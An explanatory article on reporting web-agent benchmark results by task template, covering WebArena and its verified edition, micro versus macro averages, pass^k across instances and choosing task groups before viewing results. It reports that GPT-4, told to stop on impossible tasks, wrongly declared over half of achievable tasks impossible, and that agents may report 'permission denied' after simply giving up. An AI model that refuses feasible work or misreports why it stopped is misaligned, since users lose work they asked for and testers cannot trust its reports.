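# Reporting web-agent benchmark results by task template

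## What are task templates, and how are web agents usually scored?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's instructions by operating websites through a browser. For example, a user might ask it to list last month's orders or post on a forum. The agent reads pages, clicks and types until it completes the task or stops without finishing. Researchers evaluate agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks, each with a procedure for deciding whether the agent succeeded. They usually publish a single score, the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

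Many tasks in a benchmark are variations of the same instruction. Authors often write an instruction with blanks in it, such as "fork {{repository}}" (make one's own copy of a software project), and fill the blanks in different ways to create several tests. The instruction with blanks is a task template, and each filled-in version is an instance. The percentage of all instances that an agent completes doesn't show which templates its failures came from. An agent that fails occasionally across the whole benchmark can therefore get the same score as one that always fails on certain kinds of request.

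### One task, from instruction to verdict

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working versions of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab server for software projects, and the administration pages of an online store. It also includes a map, an offline Wikipedia and small tools such as a calculator. The sites are filled with realistic data, much of it from real sites. Testers run everything on their own machines and can reset it to the same initial state, so every agent can face the same pages.

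A run is one attempt by an agent at one instance. At each step, the agent receives the instruction, the address of the current page, the open tabs and the content of the page in view. The content can be a screenshot, raw HTML, or an accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page's links, buttons and text. The agent then takes one action, which can be clicking an element, typing into a field, scrolling, switching tabs or going to an address. It receives the resulting page and repeats the process until it stops, giving an answer if the task calls for one. In the 2023 experiments, a run also ended after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page.

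A checker, which is a program or model, then determines whether the run succeeded. Its form depends on the task. For a question with a short factual answer, such as which customer has cancelled the most orders, the agent's answer must match the reference exactly. For a request to look up a customer by phone number, the answer only has to contain the right name and email address. When the wording could vary a lot, as in a comparison of walking and driving times, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

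Tasks that change something need a look at the site itself. One instruction has the agent post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The checker opens the newest post, tests that its address lies in the "nyc" forum, and searches the text for the key phrase. The agent's route there does not matter, and an agent that does nearly everything right and posts in the wrong forum gets nothing. (The verdict is only as good as the checker, and some checkers have turned out to be faulty.)

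### From 241 templates to 812 instances

Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's instructions themselves, following a few guidelines. Each instruction had to require more than one or two actions. It had to be inventive, so "create an account" became "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one". It also had to be a template, with several fillings for each blank. The Reddit example became "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", whose blanks can also be filled with GitLab and the shop. This produced 241 templates and 812 instances, about 3.4 instances per template.

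Template 270, from the store-administration site, shows the whole chain. The number comes from WebArena-Verified, a later edition of the benchmark for which the software company ServiceNow re-audited every task, reference answer and checker. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives the template's wording:

> Get the monthly count of successful orders from {{start_month}} to {{end_month}} {{year}}.

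Another blank holds a sentence specifying the answer format, here a list with a month and a count in each entry. Instance 107 fills the other blanks with May, December and 2022. Instance 108 covers January to May 2023, and ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains its checker. The reference answer lists 12 orders in January, 7 in February, 5 in March, 9 in April and 5 in May. The checker converts the agent's answer to a standard form, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month, and then compares the two lists. It also checks whether the agent correctly labelled its work as retrieving data. Instance 107 needs the same kind of comparison over eight months of 2022. Each instance is scored separately, so an agent can pass one and fail the other, though both require much the same steps.

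The main advantage of templates is that they save work. Creating a task requires thinking of a realistic request, confirming that the site supports it, and writing a checker, and most of that work carries over when only the months change. Templates also vary the details in a controlled way. If an agent handles January to May but not May to December, the type of request is the same, so the difference must come from the details or from chance.

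The variation between instances is more controlled in some templates than in others. Zhou and colleagues point out that "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" come from the same template, although the second requires repeating the operation for every repository Facebook has. Instances of a template share a high-level meaning but can differ in length and difficulty.

Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebArena-Pro* that drawing many instances from a small set of templates may also make a test less varied. They counted the templates and instances in a range of benchmarks, including VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; WebChoreArena, whose tasks are long and tedious; and WorkArena, which covers office work in ServiceNow's business software. The averages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

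| Benchmark | Templates | Instances | Instances per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 241 | 812 | 3.4 |
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 910 | 3.9 |
| WebChoreArena | 117 | 532 | 4.5 |
| WorkArena | 33 | 19,912 | 603 |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | 300 | 1 |

WorkArena has about a seventh as many task templates as WebArena, though it has far more instances (19,912 versus 812).

### Wider groups of tasks

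A task group is any set of tasks that spans more than one template. The most obvious way to group tasks is by site, with all the GitLab tasks in one group, all the map tasks in another, and usually a separate group for tasks that cover two or more sites. Tasks can also be grouped by operation. WebArena-Verified labels each task as retrieving information, navigating to a page, or changing something on the site, which closely follows the three categories Zhou and colleagues used in 2023.

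Tasks can also be grouped by whether they are achievable. WebArena includes some impossible requests, such as finding the contact number of a shop that does not publish one, and the correct response is to report that the task is impossible. Tasks can be grouped by difficulty as well, and ServiceNow offers a "Hard" subset of 258 tasks for people who want a cheaper evaluation.

Every instance belongs to several of these groups. For example, instance 44 of WebArena-Verified, "Open my todos page", comes from template 303, runs on GitLab, is a navigation task, and is achievable. It is outside the Hard subset because it takes only a basic click on a menu. If an agent fails it, the pass rates for template 303, GitLab, navigation and achievable tasks all drop.

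The same runs can be grouped in different ways. For example, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of models trained to operate computers, the largest of which, NorthCUA-Pro, completed 600 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified. Grouped by site, it completed 583 of the 764 tasks that stay on one site and 17 of the 48 that cross between sites. The same 600 successes can also be grouped by operation, into 274 changes to a site, 245 retrievals and 81 navigations.

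Even a coarse grouping of tasks can show changes that the overall score hides. In their 2023 experiments, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without an instruction to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With the instruction, the agent handled 77.78% of the impossible tasks correctly, compared with 44.44% without it. But it also wrongly declared more than half of the achievable tasks impossible, and its success rate on achievable tasks fell from 13.02% to 8.63%. Because nearly all the benchmark's tasks were achievable, the overall score fell from 14.41% to 11.70% despite the improvement on impossible tasks.

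### The overall success rate

Most comparisons of web agents use the overall success rate, which is the share of benchmark instances an agent passes. NorthCUA-Pro passed 600 of 812, or 73.9%. This rate is a micro average, in which templates with more instances count for more, whereas a macro average gives every template equal weight.

WebArena's first headline figure was GPT-4's score of 14.41%, or 117 of the 812 instances. Five computer science students scored 78.24% on one task from each of 170 templates. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents' scores then rose from roughly 14% to 61.7% in about eighteen months. The higher score came from an agent built for business use.

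The strongest recent results from a primary paper are on WebArena-Verified. In November 2026, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* listed scores of 73.9% for NorthCUA-Pro, 71.6% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, 71.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 70.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The NorthCUA team ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 itself but took the Kimi-K3 and Claude Fable 5 scores from published reports, so the conditions were not identical. NorthCUA-Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra is 19 instances out of 812.

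The 14.41% and 73.9% scores are not directly comparable because the test changed between them, although agents have certainly improved a great deal since 2023. *WebArena Verified*, the paper behind the newer edition, describes an audit that clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired checkers that did not fit their tasks, and replaced loose text matching with stricter comparison.

On the original WebArena, *WebChallenger* (June 2026) reported 56.3% for an agent built on small open-weight models. The top agent on Steel's public leaderboard, WebTactix, has a higher claimed score of 74.3%, from February 2026. That figure excludes 13 of the benchmark's 812 tasks. Counting all 812, the same 594 successes give 73.2%.

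WebArena-Pro, the last benchmark in the table above, is newer and harder. Kerboua and colleagues wrote 300 tasks for 20 web applications modelled on products such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. Of these, 96 require work across two or more applications, and 79 depend on audio or video. The team ran an AI agent on each candidate task and discarded those it solved at the first attempt. Each remaining task has a list of criteria written by people, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them.

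The best score in November 2026 was 62.3%, shared by OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. Both models scored about 70% on WebArena-Verified, though inside different agent software. The software matters a lot. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score of 37.0% on an earlier version of *WebArena-Pro*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, and reached 48.0% in the November results inside a coding agent called OpenCode.

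Because every WebArena-Pro task has its own template, a pass rate for one template there could only be 0% or 100%, from a single instance. Kerboua and colleagues break their results down by task group instead: by type of application, by one site or several, and by whether the task needs audio or video. On benchmarks with several instances per template a finer breakdown is possible, and it can separate agents whose totals are equal, as in this invented case:

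- A benchmark has ten templates with four instances each, 40 instances in all.
- Agent A passes two of the four instances of every template: 20 of 40, or 50%.
- Agent B passes all four instances of five templates and none of the other five: 20 of 40, or 50%.

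## How is a breakdown by template computed?

A breakdown by template starts from a record of every run. The tester averages the runs of each instance, then the instances of each template, and then, if a single figure is needed, the templates. The result can change a good deal depending on which runs the tester includes and how much weight each template gets.

### One row per run

The first thing to build is a table with one row for each run. WebArena-Verified makes this fairly painless, because its checker writes a result file for every task and puts the template's number in it. For the order-count task described earlier, ServiceNow's example file includes these entries:

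- `task_id`: 108
- `intent_template_id`: 270
- `sites`: shopping_admin
- `task_revision`: 2
- `status`: success
- `score`: 1.0

The revision number goes up whenever ServiceNow changes the task's definition. The file also holds the software version and two checksums, codes that change if anyone alters the checker or the task data. These details matter when comparing this year's result for template 270 with last year's, because the test may have changed slightly.

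The tester has to add the agent's name, the run number and the step limit. The file contains both the operation the task calls for and the one the agent reported, and the breakdown should use the operation the task calls for. An agent that mistakes a retrieval task for a navigation task fails it, and using the reported operation would count that failure under navigation. If tasks that span several sites have no separate group, each one counts once for every site it uses, and the site totals add up to more than the number of tasks in the benchmark.

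Here is a short log for one agent, with real task and template numbers and invented outcomes:

| Task | Template | Site | Operation | Run | Outcome | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 270 | Store administration | Retrieve | 1 | 0 | Wrong count for July |
| 107 | 270 | Store administration | Retrieve | 2 | 1 | Correct answer |
| 108 | 270 | Store administration | Retrieve | 1 | 1 | Correct answer |
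| 108 | 270 | Store administration | Retrieve | 2 | 1 | Correct answer |
| 44 | 303 | GitLab | Navigate | 1 | 0 | Agent ran out of steps |
| 44 | 303 | GitLab | Navigate | 2 | none | Checker crashed |

### Which runs count

An agent that runs out of steps has failed, because it had a chance to finish the task and a real user would still be waiting. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* notes, an agent may happen to be on the right page when it reaches the limit, and a checker that looks only at the page would pass it. WebArena-Verified therefore requires the agent to state whether it succeeded.

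The step limit belongs in the log because a run that stops at action 15 might have succeeded at action 20. A failure under a shorter limit is therefore a different result from a failure under a longer one. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.5 on the same 165 tasks with limits of 15 and 25 actions. The audit matched every condition by task number, so readers can see which tasks an agent passed under one limit but not the other.

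A crash in the checker is not evidence about the agent. ServiceNow's files record these crashes as errors, separately from failures. The toolkit scores a saved copy of the agent's answer and network traffic, so the tester can fix the checker and rescore the run without repeating it.

Other crashes are harder to classify. The website's server may go down, the connection to the model may drop, or the browser may freeze on a page the agent chose to open. A sensible rule is to repeat a run, up to a fixed number of times, when the fault lies outside the agent, and to apply this rule to every agent. The tester should write the rule down beforehand, because people are more likely to look for a technical excuse after a failure than after a success.

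Some tasks may have no result. WebArena-Verified's *Submitting Results* guide describes a package that lists how many tasks have all their files, only some of them, or none. In its example, 750 of the 812 expected tasks are complete, 12 are incomplete and 50 are missing. If the agent in this example had passed 525 tasks, it would have passed 70.0% of the complete tasks but 64.7% of the whole benchmark.

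*PatentAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on patent work, divides passes by all assigned cases, records an unavailable result separately from a zero, and gives no overall average if the result for any of its eight kinds of task is missing. Few web-agent tests could follow so strict a rule, since a single broken site would leave them without an overall score. They can at least report the range of possible pass rates over all tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks, because the Wikipedia data needed for the other 23 could not be downloaded. If an agent passes 500 of the 789, its reported rate is 63.4%, and its rate over all 812 is between 61.6% and 64.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have passed.

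That is a small range for the overall score, but the effect on a breakdown can be larger, because tasks that depend on the same missing site are likely to come from the same few templates. A template can lose most or all of its instances, and the tester should list it as untested.

### From runs to templates

Once the log is complete, the tester averages the runs of each instance. In the table above, task 107 gets 50% and task 108 gets 100%. If these were the only instances of template 270, its pass rate would be their average, 75%.

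The order of averaging matters when some instances have more runs than others. Suppose task 107 fails its only run and task 108 passes all four of its runs. Pooling the five runs gives 80%, while averaging within each instance first gives 50%. The second figure is the better summary because repeating a task makes its own result more precise but should not give the task more weight.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Although it isn't a web benchmark, it is a useful example because its 73 tasks are made from 12 templates and the paper includes every model's pass rate on every template. Each of 12 models attempted each task three times, and the paper averages the three runs of each task before averaging over tasks.

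### Micro and macro averages

Suppose a benchmark has T templates, and that the agent passes s of the n instances of a given template. There are two standard ways to get from the templates to one number:

> micro average = (sum of s over all templates) ÷ (sum of n over all templates)
>
> macro average = (sum of s ÷ n over all templates) ÷ T

With repeated runs, s is the sum of the instances' own averages and need not be a whole number. An invented benchmark with three templates shows how far apart the two can be:

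| Template | Passed | Pass rate | Weight in micro average | Weight in macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 90% | 10/15 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 of 3 | 0% | 3/15 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 50% | 2/15 | 1/3 |

The micro average is 10 passes out of 15, or 66.7%. The macro average is the mean of 90%, 0% and 50%, or 46.7%.

The gap equals the covariance between the templates' sizes and their pass rates, divided by the average size. Here the covariance is 1 and the average size is 5, so the gap is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The micro average is the higher of the two when the agent does better on templates with many instances, and the lower when it does worse on them. If every template has the same number of instances, the two averages are equal, as *RoboSeed* (2026) notes for several robotics benchmarks that give each task the same number of trials. They are also equal on WebArena-Pro, where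 Kerboua and colleagues wrote one instance per template.

On a benchmark with uneven templates, the choice can decide which model looks better. AeroCopilotBench's templates have between 2 and 12 tasks each, and these are four of its models:

| Model | Average over tasks (micro) | Average over templates (macro) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 45.5% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 35.6% |
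| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.1 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.3 points on the micro average but trails it by 1.4 on the macro average. Much of this difference comes from one template, an in-flight engine failure with 12 tasks, where GLM-5.1 scored 91.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 36.1%. That template alone adds about nine points to GLM-5.1's micro lead, more than the full 7.3. Yuan and colleagues found that only four of the 66 pairs of models change order between the two averages, and that no model moves by more than two places.

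Papers define "macro" and "micro" averages differently, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) applies both terms to steps, not templates. Its macro average is the share of correct steps within each attempt, averaged over attempts.

### Neither average is the true score

The micro average is the probability that the agent passes an instance picked at random from the whole benchmark. The macro average is the probability that it passes when a template is picked at random first, and then one of that template's instances. Both are reasonable measures, but both depend on choices that the benchmark's designers made for their own convenience.

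The micro average depends on the choice of how many instances to write for each template. If the three-template benchmark had included five more instances of template B, and the agent had failed those as well, the micro average would have dropped from 66.7% to 50%, while the macro average would have stayed the same.

The macro average depends instead on how the instances are divided into templates. Splitting template A into two templates of five instances, with 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 passed, would raise the macro average from 46.7% to 57.5% without changing the agent, the 15 instances or the results. A single result in a small template can also change the macro average a lot. One more pass on template C would add 16.7 percentage points to it, compared with 6.7 to the micro average. Template C has only two instances, so it is also hard to know how much to conclude from its pass rate.

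Someone planning to deploy an agent probably wants to know instead how often it will succeed on their users' requests. They can estimate this with a weighted average, in which each template's pass rate is weighted by the share of requests that are for that kind of task. In the example, if template A covers 80% of requests and B and C cover 10% each, the expected success rate is 77%. If A covers 10%, B 70% and C 20%, it is 19%. This assumes that the benchmark's instances resemble the users' requests, but they may well differ in details such as the length of a form.

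The weights usually have to come from outside the benchmark. When Zhou and colleagues designed WebArena, they used about 200 examples from their own browsing histories to choose which kinds of website to build, but the number of instances per template depended on how many fillings the annotators wrote. A company could get much better weights from logs of what its customers ask for. It might also give extra weight to tasks where failure is expensive, though the result would then measure expected cost rather than success rate.

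### WebArena's human baseline

WebArena's best-known comparison, between five students and AI agents, mixes the two kinds of weighting. The students' score of 78.24% comes from one task in each of 170 templates and corresponds to 133 passes. (The rates by task type are consistent with this total, since 74.68% on information-seeking tasks is 59 of 79 and 81.32% on the rest is 74 of 91.) Each sampled template therefore counts once, as in a macro average, but is represented by a single instance. The agents attempted all 812 instances, and their score is a micro average.

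The human sample also leaves out 71 of the 241 templates that Zhou and colleagues counted. However, *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) gives a total of 190 templates for the same 812 tasks. Anyone who publishes a macro average should say how many distinct template numbers went into it.

In 2023 the difference in weighting mattered little, because no plausible reweighting would have closed the 64-point gap between GPT-4 and the students. It matters more now that WebTactix, at 73.2%, is only about five points below the students. On AeroCopilotBench, switching from micro to macro averaging changed deepseek-v4-pro's score by more than ten points. A five-point gap between scores with different weights is therefore too small to show that people are still ahead, and a score of 79% would not by itself show that an agent had overtaken them.

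The most direct way to compare the agent with the students is to score it on the same 170 tasks they attempted. If that isn't possible, one could average the agent's pass rates over the 170 templates, or weight each of the students' results by the number of instances its template has. Weighting makes the human figure roughly comparable to the agents', although one attempt per template is little evidence to base it on.

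### How WebArena Verified reports results

*WebArena Verified*, the 2025 paper behind the re-audited benchmark, introduces repaired checkers and a reporting format that includes template-level macro averages, 95% confidence intervals, and breakdowns by failure mode (how a run went wrong). A confidence interval is a range of success rates compatible with the results, and it is very wide when a template has only a few instances.

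The macro average keeps a template with many fillings from dominating the score. The failure modes show differences between agents that pass rates can't. For example, two agents may both fail every instance of a template, one because it never finds the right page and the other because it finds the page but copies the wrong number.

A tester can sort failures along these lines using WebArena-Verified's result files. Each file has a separate verdict for the agent's answer and, where the task calls for it, for its network traffic, which shows the pages it opened and the changes it made. The answer includes the operation the agent believes it performed, a status such as "success", "not found" or "permission denied", and any data it retrieved, so a tester can count how many failures on a template involve the wrong operation, the wrong status or wrong data. The agent reports the status itself,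 so "permission denied" may mean that the site refused access or that the agent gave up.

Not all later users of the benchmark have adopted the format. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports an overall rate and a rate for each site, and the NorthCUA report described earlier groups its results by site and by operation. The benchmark's own leaderboard software evaluates submissions by task and site, according to the WebArena-Verified guide. Every result file includes the template number, so adding a macro average would take a few lines of code.

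### Tables, histograms and grids

The most complete display is a table with one row per template, showing passes and instances as well as the percentage. The counts are essential because a percentage alone can hide a small sample. *MAG* (2026), a web-agent benchmark paper that also reports on models trained on WebArena tasks, compares test tasks whose templates appeared in the training data with tasks whose templates did not. GPT-5.5, which received none of that training, solved 36.5% of the 159 tasks with familiar templates and 7 of the 15 others (46.7%). Without the counts, the second result would look like a clear advantage, but *MAG* calls the group of 15 too small for firm conclusions.

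Tables stop working when they get long. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lists six agents on ten sites, which makes 60 cells, and a reader can quickly see that UI-TARS completed 71.1% of the mail tasks but only 16.7% of the shopping ones. The same six agents on WebArena's 241 templates would fill 1,446 cells. All the information would be there and hardly anyone would find the pattern in it. (A table by site is shorter, but it can hide differences between templates just as the overall score does.)

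A histogram condenses the list by showing how many templates fall into each range of pass rates. It shows whether an agent performs moderately on all templates or very well on some and very badly on others. It doesn't show which templates are in each range, so two agents with opposite strengths can produce the same histogram. It also doesn't show how many instances each template has, so a template with 0 of 1 passed is in the same bar as one with 0 of 10. A template with two instances, each run once, can only have a pass rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so some of the spread in a histogram comes from small templates having few possible pass rates.

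The choice of templates in a histogram also matters. The histogram that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023 covers only the 61 templates with successful runs. It shows how evenly GPT-4 performed on templates where it had some success, but leaves out the much larger number where it had none.

A grid with templates on one axis and agents on the other, and each cell coloured by pass rate, shows whether agents fail on the same templates. A histogram or a list for a single agent cannot show this. Princeton University's page for *Online Mind2Web*, a benchmark that uses live websites, has a similar grid for individual tasks, coloured by the fraction of repeated runs in which an agent solved each task. However, all 22 entries in its results table have only one run, so each of their cells is either a pass or a fail.

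A coloured cell shows even less than a percentage does about how much evidence is behind a score. In AeroCopilotBench's grid, GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.667 on propeller overspeed (4 successes in 6 runs, on two tasks) and 0.972 on in-flight engine failure (35 in 36, on twelve tasks). The grid omits these counts, and readers have to find the number of tasks in another table. Printing counts such as "4/6" in the cells would fix this.

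### Choosing the groups before seeing the results

A tester can group the same tasks in many ways, including by site, operation, length, wording, type of form and number of pages. With enough groupings, some group will look unusually bad by luck. Suppose an agent is equally good at everything, and the tester checks 20 separate groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the tester publishes only the flagged group, readers can't know that the tester also checked 19 others.

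Defining a group by the tasks the agent failed is even more misleading. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks will fail about 50 of them. If a tester labels those 50 "hard", the reported pass rate on hard tasks will be 0%. On a second run, the agent would pass about 25 of them without having improved.

Template numbers protect well against this because the benchmark's designers assign them when they write the tasks, before any agent has run. The training-overlap groups in *MAG* are also independent of the agent's behavior, since they depend only on whether a template appeared in the training data. Yuan and colleagues went further. They checked their tasks and scoring criteria with a model that was not among the 12 they compared, then froze both before the formal evaluation.

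Groups based on difficulty need more care, because people often judge difficulty by how earlier agents performed. These groups can also change between versions. The 2025 paper's "Hard" subset of WebArena-Verified had 137 tasks, while the released *WebArena Verified* package has 258 under the same name. A score on the Hard subset means little unless the testers say which list of tasks they used.

Testers can still look through the results for patterns they didn't expect, such as an agent that seems to fail whenever a page has a date picker. They should say that they found such a pattern in the results, and then test it on data that wasn't used to find it, ideally new instances with date pickers.

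## If an agent solves one instance of a template, does it solve the others?

An agent that solves one instance of a template often doesn't solve the others, even though the instances share most of their steps. One success makes further successes on the same template more likely, but how much more varies a good deal between agents.

### Early evidence

The first figures come from the 2023 WebArena paper by Zhou and colleagues. Its histogram covers only the 61 templates with successful runs. GPT-4 solved every instance of only four of these templates, and GPT-3.5 didn't fully solve any. On many templates, the models solved just one instance.

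The 61 templates are probably those on which GPT-4 succeeded at least once. The caption's wording, "> 1 successful executions", would normally mean at least two, but that would require at least 122 successes, and GPT-4 had only 117. GPT-4 fully solved 1.7% of all 241 templates.

Some of this unevenness comes from the tasks themselves, as in the earlier example of forking one repository or all of Facebook's. An agent that manages the single fork but fails the longer task may be consistently failing long, repetitive tasks rather than behaving erratically.

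*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and moving meetings. The agents called software functions directly instead of operating a browser. Each of the 69 templates had ten tasks, with three ways of phrasing the request. GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks. On 54 templates it passed some tasks and failed others, and on the other 15 it passed all ten or failed all ten.

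Styles and colleagues took this as a sign that the tasks within a template are diverse. If they were near-copies, an agent would tend to pass or fail all ten together. But an unreliable agent would also get mixed results, even on ten equally difficult tasks.

WorkBench contains some evidence for both explanations. The calendar search returns at most five events, and GPT-4 sometimes overlooked this limit when a user asked it to cancel all future meetings with a colleague, so it cancelled only some of them. The same request is therefore harder when the colleague has eight meetings than when they have three. Other instances require no action. For example, a user may ask to schedule a catch-up with someone only if they haven't met in the past week, when they already have. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks that needed no action and 36% of the rest.

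However, GPT-4's most common error was a formatting mistake, such as leaving out the keyword that makes the software run a function. When Styles and colleagues let the agent retry up to five times after such a mistake, with more randomness in its output, its accuracy rose from 43% to 49%. The agent could already do these additional tasks but had failed them partly by chance.

### Measuring success on several instances

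Across-instance pass^k is the probability that an agent completes all of k instances drawn from one template. If the agent passed s of the template's n instances, the estimate is:

> across-instance pass^k = C(s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances from n. Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 instances and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five instances from the ten, and in 56 of them the agent passed all five. The estimate is 56 ÷ 252, or 22.2%.

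With k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary pass rate, 80%. With k = 2 it gives 62.2%, and with k = 9 or 10 it gives zero, because any set of nine or ten instances includes at least one of the two failures. For a given k, the macro average across templates gives a figure for the whole benchmark.

The formula with C counts only sets of different instances, and its estimate is unbiased if the ten instances are a random sample of the template's possible instances. Raising the pass rate to the power k gives too high an answer on average, because it treats 80% as the agent's exact long-run rate on the template, when ten instances give only an uncertain estimate of that rate. In this example, 0.8 to the fifth power is 32.8%, compared with 22.2% from the formula with C.

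A template with fewer than k instances can't contribute to the estimate. WebArena has 3.4 instances per template on average, so an estimate for k = 5 would leave out many templates. A related measure, scenario goal completion, requires success on every variant of a task, which avoids having to choose k. *ToolCompass* (2026) reports it for AppWorld, a benchmark set in a simulated world of apps.

The name pass^k more often refers to repeated attempts at the same task, as in tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that use tools while talking to a user, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). The two versions can give very different results. Suppose an agent always gets the order counts for January to May right and always gets those for May to December wrong. Its results would be consistent across repeats of either task, but the across-instance pass^2 for the pair is zero.

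Same-task results also depend on the formula. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes tests in which models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The estimated chance of passing all k attempts at a task fell from 58.3% at k = 1 to 46.9% at k = 20 for GPT-6 Astra, and from 46.3% to 11.8% for GPT-5.2. These are "plug-in" estimates, which raise each task's observed pass rate to the power k. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 attempts on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, compared with the estimated 11.8%.

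### Ten instances of 33 office tasks

The most detailed results across instances come from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a study of ServiceNow's business software, much of it by the company's own researchers. The study adapted tasks from WorkArena into 33 templates (called "task types" in the paper) with ten instances each. Each template covers one operation, such as creating an incident report, filtering a list of hardware, ordering an iPad or reading a value from a dashboard chart. The instances vary the records, filters and field values.

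The team compared three ways for an agent to use the software:

- A web agent clicks and types in a browser.
- A terminal agent writes commands that communicate directly with the software's programming interface.
- A tool-use agent chooses from 83 ready-made functions.

Each kind of agent ran on four models from early 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents were given no starting address and had to find the right page or function themselves. The team reset the software before every task. After each task, a checker looked for the required change in the software or, for requests for information, compared the agent's answer with the correct one.

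The study also included 192 GitLab tasks and 207 tasks in the business software ERPNext, but their templates have uneven numbers of instances. The consistency results therefore cover only the 330 ServiceNow tasks. They use one attempt at each instance, so this analysis required no runs beyond the main experiment.

These are the across-instance pass^k results for the web and terminal agents:

| Model | Interface | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
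|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Web | 77.9% | 60.9% | 53.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal | 78.7% | 59.6% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Web | 72.7% | 44.5% | 30.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal | 73.3% | 43.9% | 27.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Web | 69.4% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal | 77.0% | 65.5% | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Web | 62.1% | 31.4% | 20.5% | 12.1% |
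| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal | 78.5% | 57.9% | 46.8% | 33.3% |

The differences between agents can grow a lot as k increases. With Claude Opus 4.6, the web agent's score falls from 77.9% on one instance to 48.4% on all ten. With GPT-5.4, it falls from 69.4% to 15.2%, so the gap between the two grows from 8.5 points to about 33. The two Claude models are even closer at k = 1, but are also about 33 points apart at k = 10.

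Dividing the last column by the k = 1 column gives the probability that an agent that passes a randomly chosen instance of a random template also passes the other nine. This is about 62% for the web agent with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 22% with GPT-5.4.

The terminal agent is better at passing all ten instances of a template with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the web agent is better with the two Claude models, so Bechard and colleagues claim no consistency advantage for either. The tool-use agent never passed all ten instances of a template with any of the four models, partly because its functions couldn't perform the operations in 21 of the 33 templates. With Claude Opus 4.6, it still passed at least one instance of 18 templates. Showing this agent succeed on one instance would therefore be very misleading about whether it can solve the others.

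Some figures in the table don't seem to cover all 33 templates. The k = 10 figure is the share of templates on which an agent passed all ten instances. The 15.2% for GPT-5.4's web agent is 5 of 33, but no whole number of templates out of 33 gives 48.4%, which matches 15 of 31. The 40.6% figure matches 13 of 32, and the 15.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's web agent matches 5 of 32.

The most likely reason is that one or two templates lacked a complete set of ten results. This matters little here, because even with two missing templates, the 48.4% for the web agent with Claude Opus 4.6 would only fall to 45.5% if it had failed both or rise to 51.5% if it had passed both.

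### Are the failures spread out or concentrated?

Bechard and colleagues conclude that none of the agents is as reliable as its success rate suggests. For a company that wants to automate a recurring task without supervision, this is a fair conclusion. But a falling pass^k doesn't show why an agent fails, and two extreme cases help explain the possibilities:

- **Equal chances:** the agent has the same chance p of passing every task, independently of the others. Its pass^10 is p to the tenth power.
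- **All or nothing:** the agent always passes some templates and always fails the rest. Its pass^k is p for every k.

For the terminal agent with Claude Opus 4.6, p is 78.7%. Equal chances would give a pass^10 of about 9%, and all-or-nothing results would give 78.7%. The observed figure is 40.6%. The agent's failures are therefore concentrated in some templates, though not as strongly as in the all-or-nothing case. (It did much better at filling in forms than at reading or calculating displayed values.)

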